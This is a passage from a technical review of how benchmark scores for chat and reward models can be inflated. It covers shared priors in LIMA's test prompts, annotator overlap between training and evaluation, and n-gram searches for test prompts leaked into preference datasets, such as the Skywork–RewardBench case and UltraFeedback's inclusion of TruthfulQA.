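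### The Reddit prompts as a partial control

People who had no contact with Group A wrote the 70 AskReddit prompts. If shared priors helped LIMA, it should have done better against the other models on Group B's 230 prompts than on those 70.

Zhou and colleagues report the votes only for all 300 prompts together. The public release, *Dataset for LIMA*, gives the source of each test prompt but not the rival models' answers or the raters' votes. The research group GAIR hosts the dataset and asks users for contact details before granting access. Comparing the votes by prompt source would require the researchers' own records or a new run of the test, though the original answers came from commercial models as they stood in April 2023.

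Even with the votes, the control would be weak. Suppose LIMA was preferred or tied against GPT-4 on 46% of Group B's prompts and 33% of the Reddit ones, which would average to the published 43%. The standard error of that 13-point gap is almost 7 points, so even a leak that added 10 points to the published figure would be barely distinguishable from chance.

The Reddit prompts differ from Group B's in more than who wrote them. They are questions meant to start a conversation, and the authors picked them by hand from the most upvoted posts. Many invite opinions or anecdotes, while Group B's prompts may ask for practical help. Some models' pretraining data may also include the original threads and their replies. Any of these differences could cause a gap in results between the two sets. Scoring Alpaca 65B, which was not trained on Group A's examples, against GPT-4 on the same two sets would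 help distinguish these causes from a leak.

The most direct test would be to retrain LIMA with Group A's 200 examples replaced by similar ones from people outside the team, and see whether its results worsened more on Group B's prompts than on the prompts from Reddit. The LIMA paper reports no such run.

### Authors' prompts in other studies

In some related projects, the authors wrote test prompts but not the training examples. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a Meta team that included several of LIMA's authors wrote 64 of the 1,130 test prompts. The training data came from a public collection of human-written examples and from web pages for which a model had written the instructions. If knowing the test influenced that training set, it did so through the team's choices about what to collect and keep. The team's prompts made up less than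 6% of the test pool, so they could not have changed the overall result much.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes two other test sets from the period. Self-Instruct, which presents a method for having models generate training examples, uses 252 test instructions written by its own authors on subjects such as email and programming. The team behind Koala, another early chatbot, gathered 180 real queries that users had posted online and discarded any whose wording overlapped too much with its training data. Taking queries from outside users addresses the risk that test and training prompts reflect the same people's assumptions, and the overlap filter addresses copied text. Sealed prompt sets offer stronger protection because the people writing training examples cannot see them.

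### LIMA on other people's prompts

Later studies tested LIMA, or new models trained on its data, with prompts that its authors had not written. Li and colleagues reported that the original 65B model had a 62.7% win rate against DaVinci003 on the first version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. In its authors' own test, LIMA's win rate against DaVinci003 was 54.5%. Crowd workers judged that earlier test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 depended on Group B's prompts.

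The comparison with GPT-4 looks less favourable. GPT-4 beat DaVinci003 in 95.3% of those AlpacaEval comparisons, and by the Bradley-Terry formula LIMA would then beat GPT-4 about 8% of the time. On the authors' own prompts, with GPT-4 again as the judge, LIMA's answer won 19% of the time. A leak could produce that difference, but so could error in the estimate, which is rough because it goes through a third model and depends on win rates close to 100%.

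*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether models have an advantage on prompts from the same source as their training data. It trained MPT models, an open-source family, either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on Instruct, a much larger collection built mostly for conventional language tasks. GPT-4 then judged their answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. At 30 billion parameters, the LIMA-trained model won 60.7% of comparisons against a model trained on all of Instruct and 79.5% against one trained on 1,000 Instruct examples. On 300 test prompts from Instruct, which should have favored the Instruct-trained models, GPT-4 still strongly preferred the LIMA-trained model to both.

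Jha and colleagues also compared the LIMA-only model with one trained on LIMA's data plus 1,000 Instruct examples. The LIMA-only model won about 53% of comparisons on LIMA's prompts and 66.9% on Instruct's, the reverse of a home advantage. This result is less informative than it looks, because both models had trained on Group A's examples, so any benefit from them would largely cancel. The LIMA-only model's wins over the Instruct-only models are better evidence that its appeal extended beyond LIMA's own test prompts.

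Zhao and colleagues trained several smaller models on LIMA's data and scored them against GPT-4 Turbo on the newer AlpacaEval. With Llama-2-7B as the base, LIMA's examples and Alpaca's 52,000 both gave a win rate of 2.74%. LIMA's gave a higher win rate than Alpaca's with Llama-2-13B (5.64% against 3.90%) and with Mistral-7B (6.76% against 3.42%). LIMA's data therefore kept its advantage on prompts from outside LIMA with two of the three base models. Zhao and colleagues also found that a 7B model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers beat one trained on LIMA's data, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3% across five prompt sets. One of those sets was LIMA's own, so any advantage LIMA's data had on its own prompts was too small to make up for its other weaknesses.

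These results make it unlikely that shared priors account for most of LIMA's success against weaker models. They are less useful for assessing an effect of a few points, because nearly all of them come from judge models, which tend to reward long, well-organised answers. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers and used more bullet points. A style that judge models reward on any prompt would raise scores both on LIMA's own test prompts and on other prompts.

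*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives an example of how much such a style can help a model win comparisons. On GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems, a model trained on LIMA's data had a higher win rate than one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples, although it got many answers wrong. LIMA's authors weren't involved in creating those problems, so their shared priors can't explain the wins. Whether so little training is enough for harder tasks is a separate dispute. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the hypothesis implies.

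## The same annotators on the training side and the test side

LIMA used two separate groups of authors, though they had talked to each other. Many projects use one team for both training and testing. Annotator overlap means that someone who wrote or labelled the training data also writes the test items or rates the answers in the final evaluation. The score then depends partly on how well the model has learned how those particular people write and judge, even if every test prompt is new to it.

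Overlap works differently for writers and raters. Someone who writes test items leaves habits in the text, and a model may know those habits from the same person's training examples. A rater who only picks between answers leaves nothing in the text, but votes according to the taste that shaped the model. (A judge model that also labelled the training data behaves like such a rater.)

### Writers a model can recognise

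*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured the effect of having the same writers behind training and test items in three language-understanding datasets. Crowd workers wrote the items, each of which had a correct answer. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice science questions, CommonsenseQA has everyday ones, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model then close to the best available, and ran three experiments.

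In the first experiment, adding the writer's identity to each item as an extra input raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12).

Models aren't normally told who wrote an item, so the second experiment tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text alone. It had to assign each item to one of the dataset's five most productive writers or to "other". Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, who had written 24% of the questions, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers. Recognising a writer can help a model answer correctly without understanding the question. For instance, if a writer tends to make the correct option the longest, a model that has learned this pattern can choose by length.

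In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues re-split the data so that the test items came from writers absent from the training set. They compared accuracy on this split with accuracy on a random split of the same size. The last column of the table gives the difference for five groups of five less productive writers.

| Dataset | Items | Writers | Accuracy without and with writer's identity | Change on unseen writers, in points |
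|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The OpenBookQA test groups were small, at roughly 45 to 130 questions each, but accuracy fell in all five.

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the unseen writers wrote harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out all the items by one productive writer, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing other items to keep its size constant. If the items were just hard, training on a few of them should have made little difference. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI. Some of the rise may come from shared subject matter, since a person who writes hundreds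 of questions probably returns to favourite topics, but that overlap would also raise scores whenever the same writers supply both the training and test items.

Geva and colleagues conclude that two of the three datasets showed annotator bias. They suggest that MNLI was the exception because it is much larger and relies less on a few prolific writers. They propose having different people write the training and test items, and testing models on items from new writers during data collection.

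### From writers to raters

In preference data, the annotator often only chooses between two answers that models have written. The text then has no trace of who chose, so a reward model trained on everyone's votes together can't apply one person's taste to that person's comparisons. It learns something closer to the group's average taste. Overlap among raters therefore inflates a score only to the extent that the group differs from the people the score is supposed to represent. (On a site where raters also write the prompts, the prompts may give them away.)

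The size of that difference depends more on the number of raters than on the number of votes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on how far a reward model's measured error can stray from its error across the whole population. If m raters each label n comparisons, the bound depends on

W/(mn) + B/m

where W is how much the error varies within one rater's comparisons, on average, and B is how much the average error varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the W term. With 40 raters, B/40 remains however many comparisons they label, and halving its contribution to the error takes about 160 raters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater.

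Suppose people differ in how often they prefer model A to model B, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 40 randomly chosen people will typically differ from the population's average by about 1.6 points, in either direction. But if A's developer trained it on the choices of those same 40 people, the error will tend to favour A, because A has learned their particular preferences.

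Barreto and colleagues found the predicted pattern in simulations, where reward models trained on more raters did better on 500 new raters. The simulated raters liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. Real people have more complicated tastes but also share many of them, so the simulations are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, to predict how individual annotators rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. The data contained about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 real annotators. Giving the model an annotator's identity number improved its predictions a lot when that person had other ratings in the training data. The benefit was negligible for new annotators, as expected, because the model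 had seen no ratings linked to their numbers.

More surprisingly, age, gender, race and education also improved predictions for known annotators, but again hardly at all for new ones. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model was apparently using the profile to identify individuals. An evaluator who tested only on new texts labeled by known annotators would have concluded that the model had learned how demographic groups judge language.

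### InstructGPT's outside labellers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known attempt to check for rater overlap in a chatbot's training. It describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked model outputs to train the reward model, and then rated the finished models in the main evaluation.

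Ouyang and colleagues put all of each customer's prompts into just one of the training, validation and test sets. They also capped each customer at 200 prompts and removed prompts with a long shared opening. These steps guard against leakage from customers who repeatedly submit the same request in slightly different words, but they don't affect overlap between the training and test labellers.

The InstructGPT team hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. The training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The separate group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers did, so fitting the model to the training labellers' taste can't explain much of that lead. The separate group's votes don't seem to have been noisier, since its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared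 with 72.6% for the training labellers.

Another experiment measured the effect on reward models. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out labellers with 69.6%. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when tested on new people. If the higher figure included comparisons that the models had trained on, some of the gap would be ordinary overfitting to examples. A 2.8-point gap in predicting labellers' choices also does not imply the same gap in a chatbot's win rate.

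These results are reassuring about new individuals but are weaker evidence about new kinds of people. The outside labellers came from the same two vendors as the original team, although they didn't take its screening test. Ouyang and colleagues call the check an initial study and note that their labellers don't represent everyone who will use the models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar problem with raters who work under sustained strain. If strain changes their preferences and the held-out votes come from the same workforce, the model's outputs will match those votes and the evaluation will miss the distortion.

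Ouyang and colleagues also changed the criteria between training and testing. Labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. This change should have made knowledge of the labellers' earlier choices somewhat less useful.

### Newer preference models on new people

Researchers now often build reward models that adapt to individual users, which makes the choice of test users matter more. According to Barreto and colleagues, the developers of one such method, variational preference learning (VPL), had tested it only on users who were also in the training data. *LoRe* (2025) later compared several methods on known and new users, including users from PRISM, a public collection of conversations rated by about 1,500 people. It put 643 PRISM users in each group, with fewer than four examples per user on average. VPL did well on known users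 but significantly worse on new ones.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) splits its data so that the validation set has known users with new prompts, the calibration set has new users with known prompts, and the test set has new users with new prompts. Lower accuracy on the test set than on the validation set would suggest that the model depends on particular users, provided the new users aren't harder to predict for other reasons.

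A score on new users is hard to interpret without a comparable score on users from the training set. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a conventional reward model on 1,113 PRISM users and tested it on 278 others, and it picked the preferred answer 64% of the time. That score could mean that the model does much worse on new users than on those it was trained on, or that PRISM preferences are hard to predict for anyone.

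Annotators are at least partly inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. These cases came from a search for large gaps, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Random inconsistency limits the damage from using the same annotators for training and testing, since a model can't learn a preference that a person doesn't reliably have.

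People also share many preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), each item tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Without any information about the user, the best models chose correctly 70% to 75% of the time, apparently because most people like clear and constructive answers. When the models were given the user's own criteria, accuracy rose to about 98% or 99%. A model that learns one group's preferences therefore learns much about other people's too, which is consistent with the small drop for InstructGPT. But individual tastes still differ enough that a model can gain an advantage when the people who supplied its training preferences also rate its answers.

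### Raters who have seen it before

A rater may also have seen the test prompts, or an early model's answers to them, before the official rating. If that rater's earlier choices were used in training, the annotator overlap includes the test prompts themselves. Otherwise, the model gains nothing from the rater's earlier exposure, but the rating can still be biased.

The bias arises because a rater who expects one answer to be better may read it charitably and search the other for mistakes. Contractors who have spent months comparing drafts of a model know roughly how it writes, and may know that the new version is meant to be an improvement. InstructGPT's labellers, for instance, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room throughout the project, so they could have picked up what the researchers hoped for, though nothing shows that they did.

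Hiding the models' names removes the most direct cue to which model wrote an answer, and randomising the order stops raters from learning that the new model is always on the left. But a rater who remembers a draft's phrasing can still recognise its successor. The draft may also have become the rater's standard for a good answer. If it warned that a landlord's deadline might not be legally binding, for example, the rater may now mark down any answer that omits the warning. That could make the judgement better informed, or it could reward a mistake that the rater never checked.

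No one seems to have measured this effect directly in language-model evaluation. The nearest evidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowd workers checked answers for a list of errors and then scored their overall quality, while a second group gave only the overall score. In almost every case, the first group's scores followed the listed errors more closely, so the checklist had changed what those raters paid attention to.

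The checklist had only a small effect on the models' average scores. Without it, Falcon 40B scored 3.79 on a five-point scale and MPT 30B scored 3.76. With it, Falcon scored 3.66 and MPT scored 3.77. The order at the top changed, but differences this small could be chance. The raters had also completed the checklist only moments before, whereas a contractor might be remembering a draft from weeks earlier. Hosking and colleagues were concerned enough about carry-over to bar anyone from doing both kinds of task.

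Clinical trials provide measurements of a comparable problem, because in some trials the people who assess patients are told which treatment each patient received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, reports that these unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit when the outcome was a subjective yes-or-no judgement. The odds ratio under unblinded assessment was 0.64 times the odds ratio under blinded assessment, where 1 would mean no difference and a lower value means that unblinded assessors found a larger benefit. A single study that pooled many trials produced this estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. When the review combined four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01.

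Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a subjective judgement, so the first figure is more relevant. Roughly, the same change in odds would turn an even match between two models into a 61% win rate, with a range from 51% to 70%. But this is the effect of knowing which treatment is which, and making answers anonymous already removes most of that knowledge. The effect is a reason to hide model names, but it probably overstates the bias that remains when raters have only their memories to go on.

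### When the group's taste is the target

A developer might reply that the goal is to match the taste of a stable group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets InstructGPT this way. In its account, the annotators extended the designers' own judgement, and OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with the researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold. Ouyang and colleagues also describe their method as aligning a model to a specific reference group, and don't claim that their labellers are the right source of preferences for everybody.

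The reply is sound if the score is meant to represent only this group's preferences. The group can even provide better judgments than outside annotators, because its members know the instructions and apply them consistently.

The reply is weaker if the developer really wants the model to match the designers' judgement. If a labeller agrees with the researchers on 75% of comparisons, the model may learn some of the labeller's preferences from the other 25%, and the same labeller will then reward it for them in the final test. Ratings from the researchers, or from newly trained labellers who follow the same instructions, would expose the problem.

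Using the same annotators for training and testing is easiest to justify when an assistant is built to serve one person. That person's votes should be used for both, as long as the model hasn't trained on the test prompts, because votes from a panel of strangers wouldn't measure how well the assistant serves that person.

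## Test prompts inside preference training sets

What authors and annotators remember of a test leaves no record to search. Test prompts that end up in the training text itself are easier to find, provided the developer has published the data. The usual method is n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. (Some tools count tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, but the principle is the same.)

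### Searching for shared runs of words

The auditor first cuts each test prompt and each training prompt into overlapping runs of n words. A prompt of w words contains w − n + 1 runs, so a 22-word prompt has 15 runs of eight words. A program then looks for runs that occur in both a test prompt and a training prompt. Finally, the auditor decides how much overlap counts as a match.

Developers differ widely on how much overlap counts as a leak. The script behind the best-known leak on RewardBench counts any shared run of seven words. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open chatbots, uses runs of eight tokens and requires them to cover more than half of the test prompt within a single training example. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses runs of five and a threshold of 30%.

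Suppose a test prompt reads: "Answer the following question in one short sentence. Which dish suits a beginner: plain omelette, cheese soufflé, beef Wellington or lemon tart?" The table compares it with four possible training prompts.

| Training prompt | Any shared run of 7 words | 8-word runs cover over 50% | 5-word runs cover over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text with "child" in place of "beginner" | Match | Match (95%) | Match (95%) |
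| "Which dish suits a beginner: lemon tart, beef Wellington, cheese soufflé or plain omelette?" | No match | No match (0%) | No match (23%) |
| "I have never cooked before. Should I start with an omelette, a soufflé, a Wellington or a tart?" | No match | No match (0%) | No match (0%) |
| "Answer the following question in one short sentence. Why does bread go stale?" | Match | No match (36%) | Match (36%) |

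All three rules miss the question if it is paraphrased or its answer options are reversed. Two of them flag the question about bread because of its stock opening, even though it is unrelated to cooking for beginners. Shorter runs and lower thresholds catch more disguised copies but also produce more false matches.

An embedding model can help find paraphrases. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Tülu team tried this but went back to n-grams because they found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase of a test prompt from a prompt of the same kind. The first is item leakage and the second is tuning to the test distribution, and a similarity score alone doesn't separate the two. Some later projects use both methods. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies, then for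 8-word runs with a 50% threshold, then for similar meanings. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers tuned their matching score by repeatedly reading samples of what it flagged.

### The first Skywork dataset

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected 81,973 preference pairs from about 378,000 public ones and used them to train two reward models. In October 2024, the models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. The RewardBench team then told the researchers that many of the training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark.

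Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, published the details under the username natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The search found 673 RewardBench prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt.

| Part of RewardBench | Matching prompts | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 | 44% |
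| Mathematics | 233 | 35% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 65 | 10% |
| LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice ignored instructions | 36 | 5% |
| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark | 42 | 6% |

RewardBench has just under 3,000 items, so the matches amount to over a fifth of it. Both figures probably overstate the number of separate leaks. RewardBench poses the same coding problems in several languages, and each language produced between 44 and 53 matches, so the 297 code matches may come from only about 50 problems. The published script also searches each source of the Skywork data separately and adds up the matches, so a benchmark prompt that matches in two sources counts twice.

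Some of the matches are too long to be accidental. The script adds a point for every shared run of 7 to 13 words, so an unbroken passage of L shared words scores 7L − 63. The top three matches scored 2,128, 350 and 294, which fits shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, not counting one-letter words. One is a long set of rules for a guessing game about the user's personality, and another asks the model to act as a novelist. But a match that scores one point could be just a stock phrase. In competition mathematics, "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers" is long enough to count, so the mathematics total may include false matches.

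### Prompts that a model invented

Most of the overlap between the Skywork data and RewardBench came from Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts generated by a language model. Nobody seems to have copied RewardBench into the Skywork data.

The Magpie Ultra dataset was built with Magpie, a method that gets its prompts from a chat model. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins, so a model given only the marker that opens the user's turn writes a message that a user might send. Magpie repeats this many times to collect prompts, then has a model answer them. For Magpie Ultra, the model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. In the whole Skywork set, 5,402 pairs matched a test prompt, and about 4,950 of them were among the 27,785 pairs from Magpie Ultra. natolambert wrote, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated."

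Llama probably reproduced some of these prompts from Meta's training data when asked for new ones. A prompt could then pass from a web page or an older dataset into Llama, from Llama into Magpie Ultra, and from there into a reward model whose developers had never seen the benchmark.

This could have happened without Meta training on RewardBench. Some of the benchmark's LLMBar prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so the benchmark and Llama may share a source. That matters a great deal for judging Meta's conduct, but it makes no difference to the reward model, which was trained on the prompts either way.

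Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated a million texts from OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, by giving it only the opening markers of a chat. They compared each text with the 939,000 examples from the model's first stage of chat training. One text repeated an equation from the training data with the same correct answer and four altered wrong answers. A character-by-character comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for a memorised text, while an embedding model scored it at 0.986. The researchers conservatively estimate that character comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of the training data that the model reproduced.

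An n-gram search would probably have caught that equation because the question's wording was intact, so the undercount doesn't apply directly to the Skywork search. OLMo 2 13B is also far smaller than the model behind Magpie Ultra. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reproduce its training prompts, often with small changes, without being asked for any particular one. Developers who train on machine-written prompts should therefore check them as carefully as text from the web.

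### Scores after the cleaning

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the Magpie Ultra part and retrained both reward models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. If the leak had inflated the scores, retraining should have lowered them, most of all in the reasoning category, which contains the mathematics and code.

| RewardBench category | 8B model, before and after | 27B model, before and after |
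|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8, 94.7 | 95.8, 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3, 88.4 | 91.4, 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6, 92.7 | 92.0, 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2, 96.7 | 96.1, 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5, 93.1 | 93.8, 94.3 |

Both averages and both reasoning scores rose. Liu and colleagues saw this as a reason to doubt that the overlap was real contamination, and suggested that many of the removed pairs contained preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench.

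The cleaned set still had 445 matching training prompts, which matched 460 RewardBench prompts, down from 673 before cleaning. Cleaning had therefore removed most of the suspicious training data but less than a third of the overlap with the test. Liu and colleagues also trained on a version without any matching pairs and report virtually identical results, which is much better evidence that the overlap hadn't raised the scores.

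The result is weaker evidence that cleaning improves a reward model. The half-point rise is about 15 items in 3,000, close to the sampling error of roughly 0.4 points. The researchers also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which alone could have made a small difference.

The same script also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K, a collection used to train several leading reward models, and for 381 in Nectar, another preference set. Yet the same 8B Llama model scored 86.9 after training on Preference 700K, against 92.5 with the first Skywork set. The two sets differ in many other ways, but a count of matching prompts is a poor guide to how far a score is inflated. The RewardBench leaderboard now flags models known to have trained on the first Skywork set, but the flag doesn't show how much their scores benefited.

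### Leaked prompts and leaked labels

The Skywork leak may have had so little effect partly because the prompts leaked without RewardBench's labels for which answer is better, and those labels are what a reward model has to predict on the test.

In symbols, a reward model r gets a RewardBench item right if r(x, y_c) is greater than r(x, y_r), where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The standard training method takes pairs of the same form and minimises

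loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the whole item is in the training set, including the prompt and both answers, every training step on it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, which is the difference the benchmark checks. Suppose the model begins by scoring the rejected answer one point higher, for a loss of 1.31. Training that puts the chosen answer two points ahead cuts the loss to 0.13, and the model now gets the item right. It may have learned why the chosen answer is better, or it may only have memorised the pair.

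If a benchmark's prompt leaks without its answers, the model trains on a different pair of answers to that prompt. This helps with the test item only if the reason for preferring one of those answers also applies to the benchmark's pair. For example, a model trained to prefer a clear explanation of a mathematics problem over a rambling one hasn't necessarily learned to spot a wrong step in a third. If the labeller preferred the worse answer, the training can make the model worse at judging the test item.

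In the Magpie sets, each prompt came with five machine-written answers. ArmoRM, another reward model, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. This process did not use RewardBench's own answers or preference labels. The Magpie Ultra overlap therefore leaked only prompts, which makes the flat scores after cleaning unsurprising.

The searches can't distinguish the two kinds of leak because the RewardBench script and the Tülu check both compare only prompts. The Tülu check does this because developers often discard a dataset's original answers and generate new ones. An auditor who finds a match should also compare the answers and check which one each dataset marks as better. In an intermediate case, the benchmark's chosen answer appears in training as the winner over a different rival. The model has then learned to score that answer highly, which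 is most of what it needs to rank the benchmark pair correctly.

### What the Tülu 3 check found

The Tülu team checked public training sets for overlaps with the benchmarks they planned to use to score their models. This table lists some of the largest overlaps.

| Training set | Benchmark | Benchmark prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with public chatbots | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
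| ShareGPT, conversations that ChatGPT users shared | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| OpenAssistant 2, conversations by volunteers | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca, programming tasks | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR, mathematics problems | MATH | 18.2% |
| WildChat, conversations with GPT-4 | Do-Anything-Now, a safety test | 54.0% |

The percentages are shares of the benchmark, which is c in the earlier inflation formula. The overlapping share of the training set can be far smaller. In WildJailbreak, a set of safety prompts, the team had to delete only 0.7% of the examples, but these matched 8.2% of one safety test and 6.3% of another. Knowing that less than 1% of the training data overlaps with a test therefore reveals little about how much of the test leaked.

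The Tülu team counted a training set as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of any benchmark. They dropped some of these sets and removed the matching examples from others. Repeated rounds of cleaning slightly lowered performance, possibly because the leaks had been raising scores or because the deleted examples were good training data.

A different check found a few matches in the preference data. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports that the released mixture for the 8B model overlapped with 1.24% of AlpacaEval, or about ten prompts. Preference training had raised that model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4% to 33.5%. Ignoring the length correction, going from 12.4% to a perfect score on those ten prompts would have added only about 1.1 points. The other 20 points need a different explanation, such as undetected paraphrases, a style that the judge scores highly, or better answers.

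Training on related prompts can raise a benchmark score even when few or none of them are copies of test prompts. In another of the team's experiments, leaving WildChat out of the 8B model's first stage of chat training cut its AlpacaEval score from 12.4% to 7.5%. WildChat isn't on the team's list of sets that matched more than 5% of AlpacaEval. The model evidently benefited from training on real user requests similar to those in the test, a similarity that an n-gram search is not designed to detect.

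### UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference set, contains every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024) reports that this part of UltraFeedback has 817 questions and 3,268 scored answers. This is closer to a leak of labels than the Skywork case, because a model trained on the scores learns which answers to the test questions a judge considers good.

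*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that its team searched the dataset for 13-word runs shared with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, and removed 48 samples. The team didn't check other benchmarks thoroughly and advised users to do so themselves, which not everyone did. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a discussion on a Hugging Face leaderboard's forum, natolambert pointed out that the popular chatbot Zephyr-7b-beta had been trained on UltraFeedback and had probably received an unrealistic boost. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists this overlap among those that the Tülu 3 check found.

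The size of the boost is unclear. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot on many preference sets. Its truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 69.3 with UltraFeedback, the largest gain of any set in that comparison.

Other preference sets also raised the truthfulness score, to 67.4 with half a million pairs from Stack Exchange and to 65.6 with the 158,530 pairs of HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements. When Ivison and colleagues cut both sets to UltraFeedback's size, the scores fell to 56.2 and 60.0. UltraFeedback kept a clear advantage at equal size, and some of it could come from the leaked questions, so the scores from the full sets don't rule out an effect of the leak.

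The Tülu 3 results suggest that most of the TruthfulQA gain did not come from leaked questions. Tülu 3 used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and SmolTulu found only 0.61% of TruthfulQA, about five questions, in the 8B model's preference data. Preference training still raised the TruthfulQA score by 9 points for the 8B model and 12 for the 70B model, compared with almost 13 for Ivison and colleagues' model. The comparison is rough because the base models and the rest of the data were different. Measuring the leak's effect directly would require training the same model on UltraFeedback with and without the TruthfulQA questions.

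### Telling a copy from a shared template

Stock phrases are a particular problem in open-ended writing tasks, where hundreds of unrelated prompts may begin with the same instructions about tone and format. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* by adding a second condition to the n-gram search. They compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed any that matched a test prompt exactly, apart from trivial differences. They also removed any that shared both enough n-grams and a "substantive anchor" with a test prompt, meaning something specific such as the same quoted title, named person, report or long source text.

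Under this rule, two requests for a formal 500-word book review match only if they name the same book. Weng and colleagues also chose not to count shared single words, because long writing prompts share so many general academic expressions.

The search removed 27 prompts, or 0.2%. All came from one writing collection; 15 matched a creative-writing benchmark and 12 matched WritingBench. None matched the newer version of Arena-Hard. One of the models, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose from 28.3 to 47.8 on that version after training, and copied prompts of the kind this search detects can't explain the rise.

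The rule probably has few false alarms, but it can miss real copies. A test prompt that asks for a short poem about autumn contains no title or name, so the rule would miss a lightly reworded version in the training data. The 27 are training prompts, so, as with WildJailbreak, the count doesn't show how much of each benchmark they covered. The final training set also kept almost 5,000 writing prompts. The gains on the two writing benchmarks, up to 20 points for one small model, may therefore come partly from practice on the same kind of task.

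## Training on earlier prompts from a live voting site

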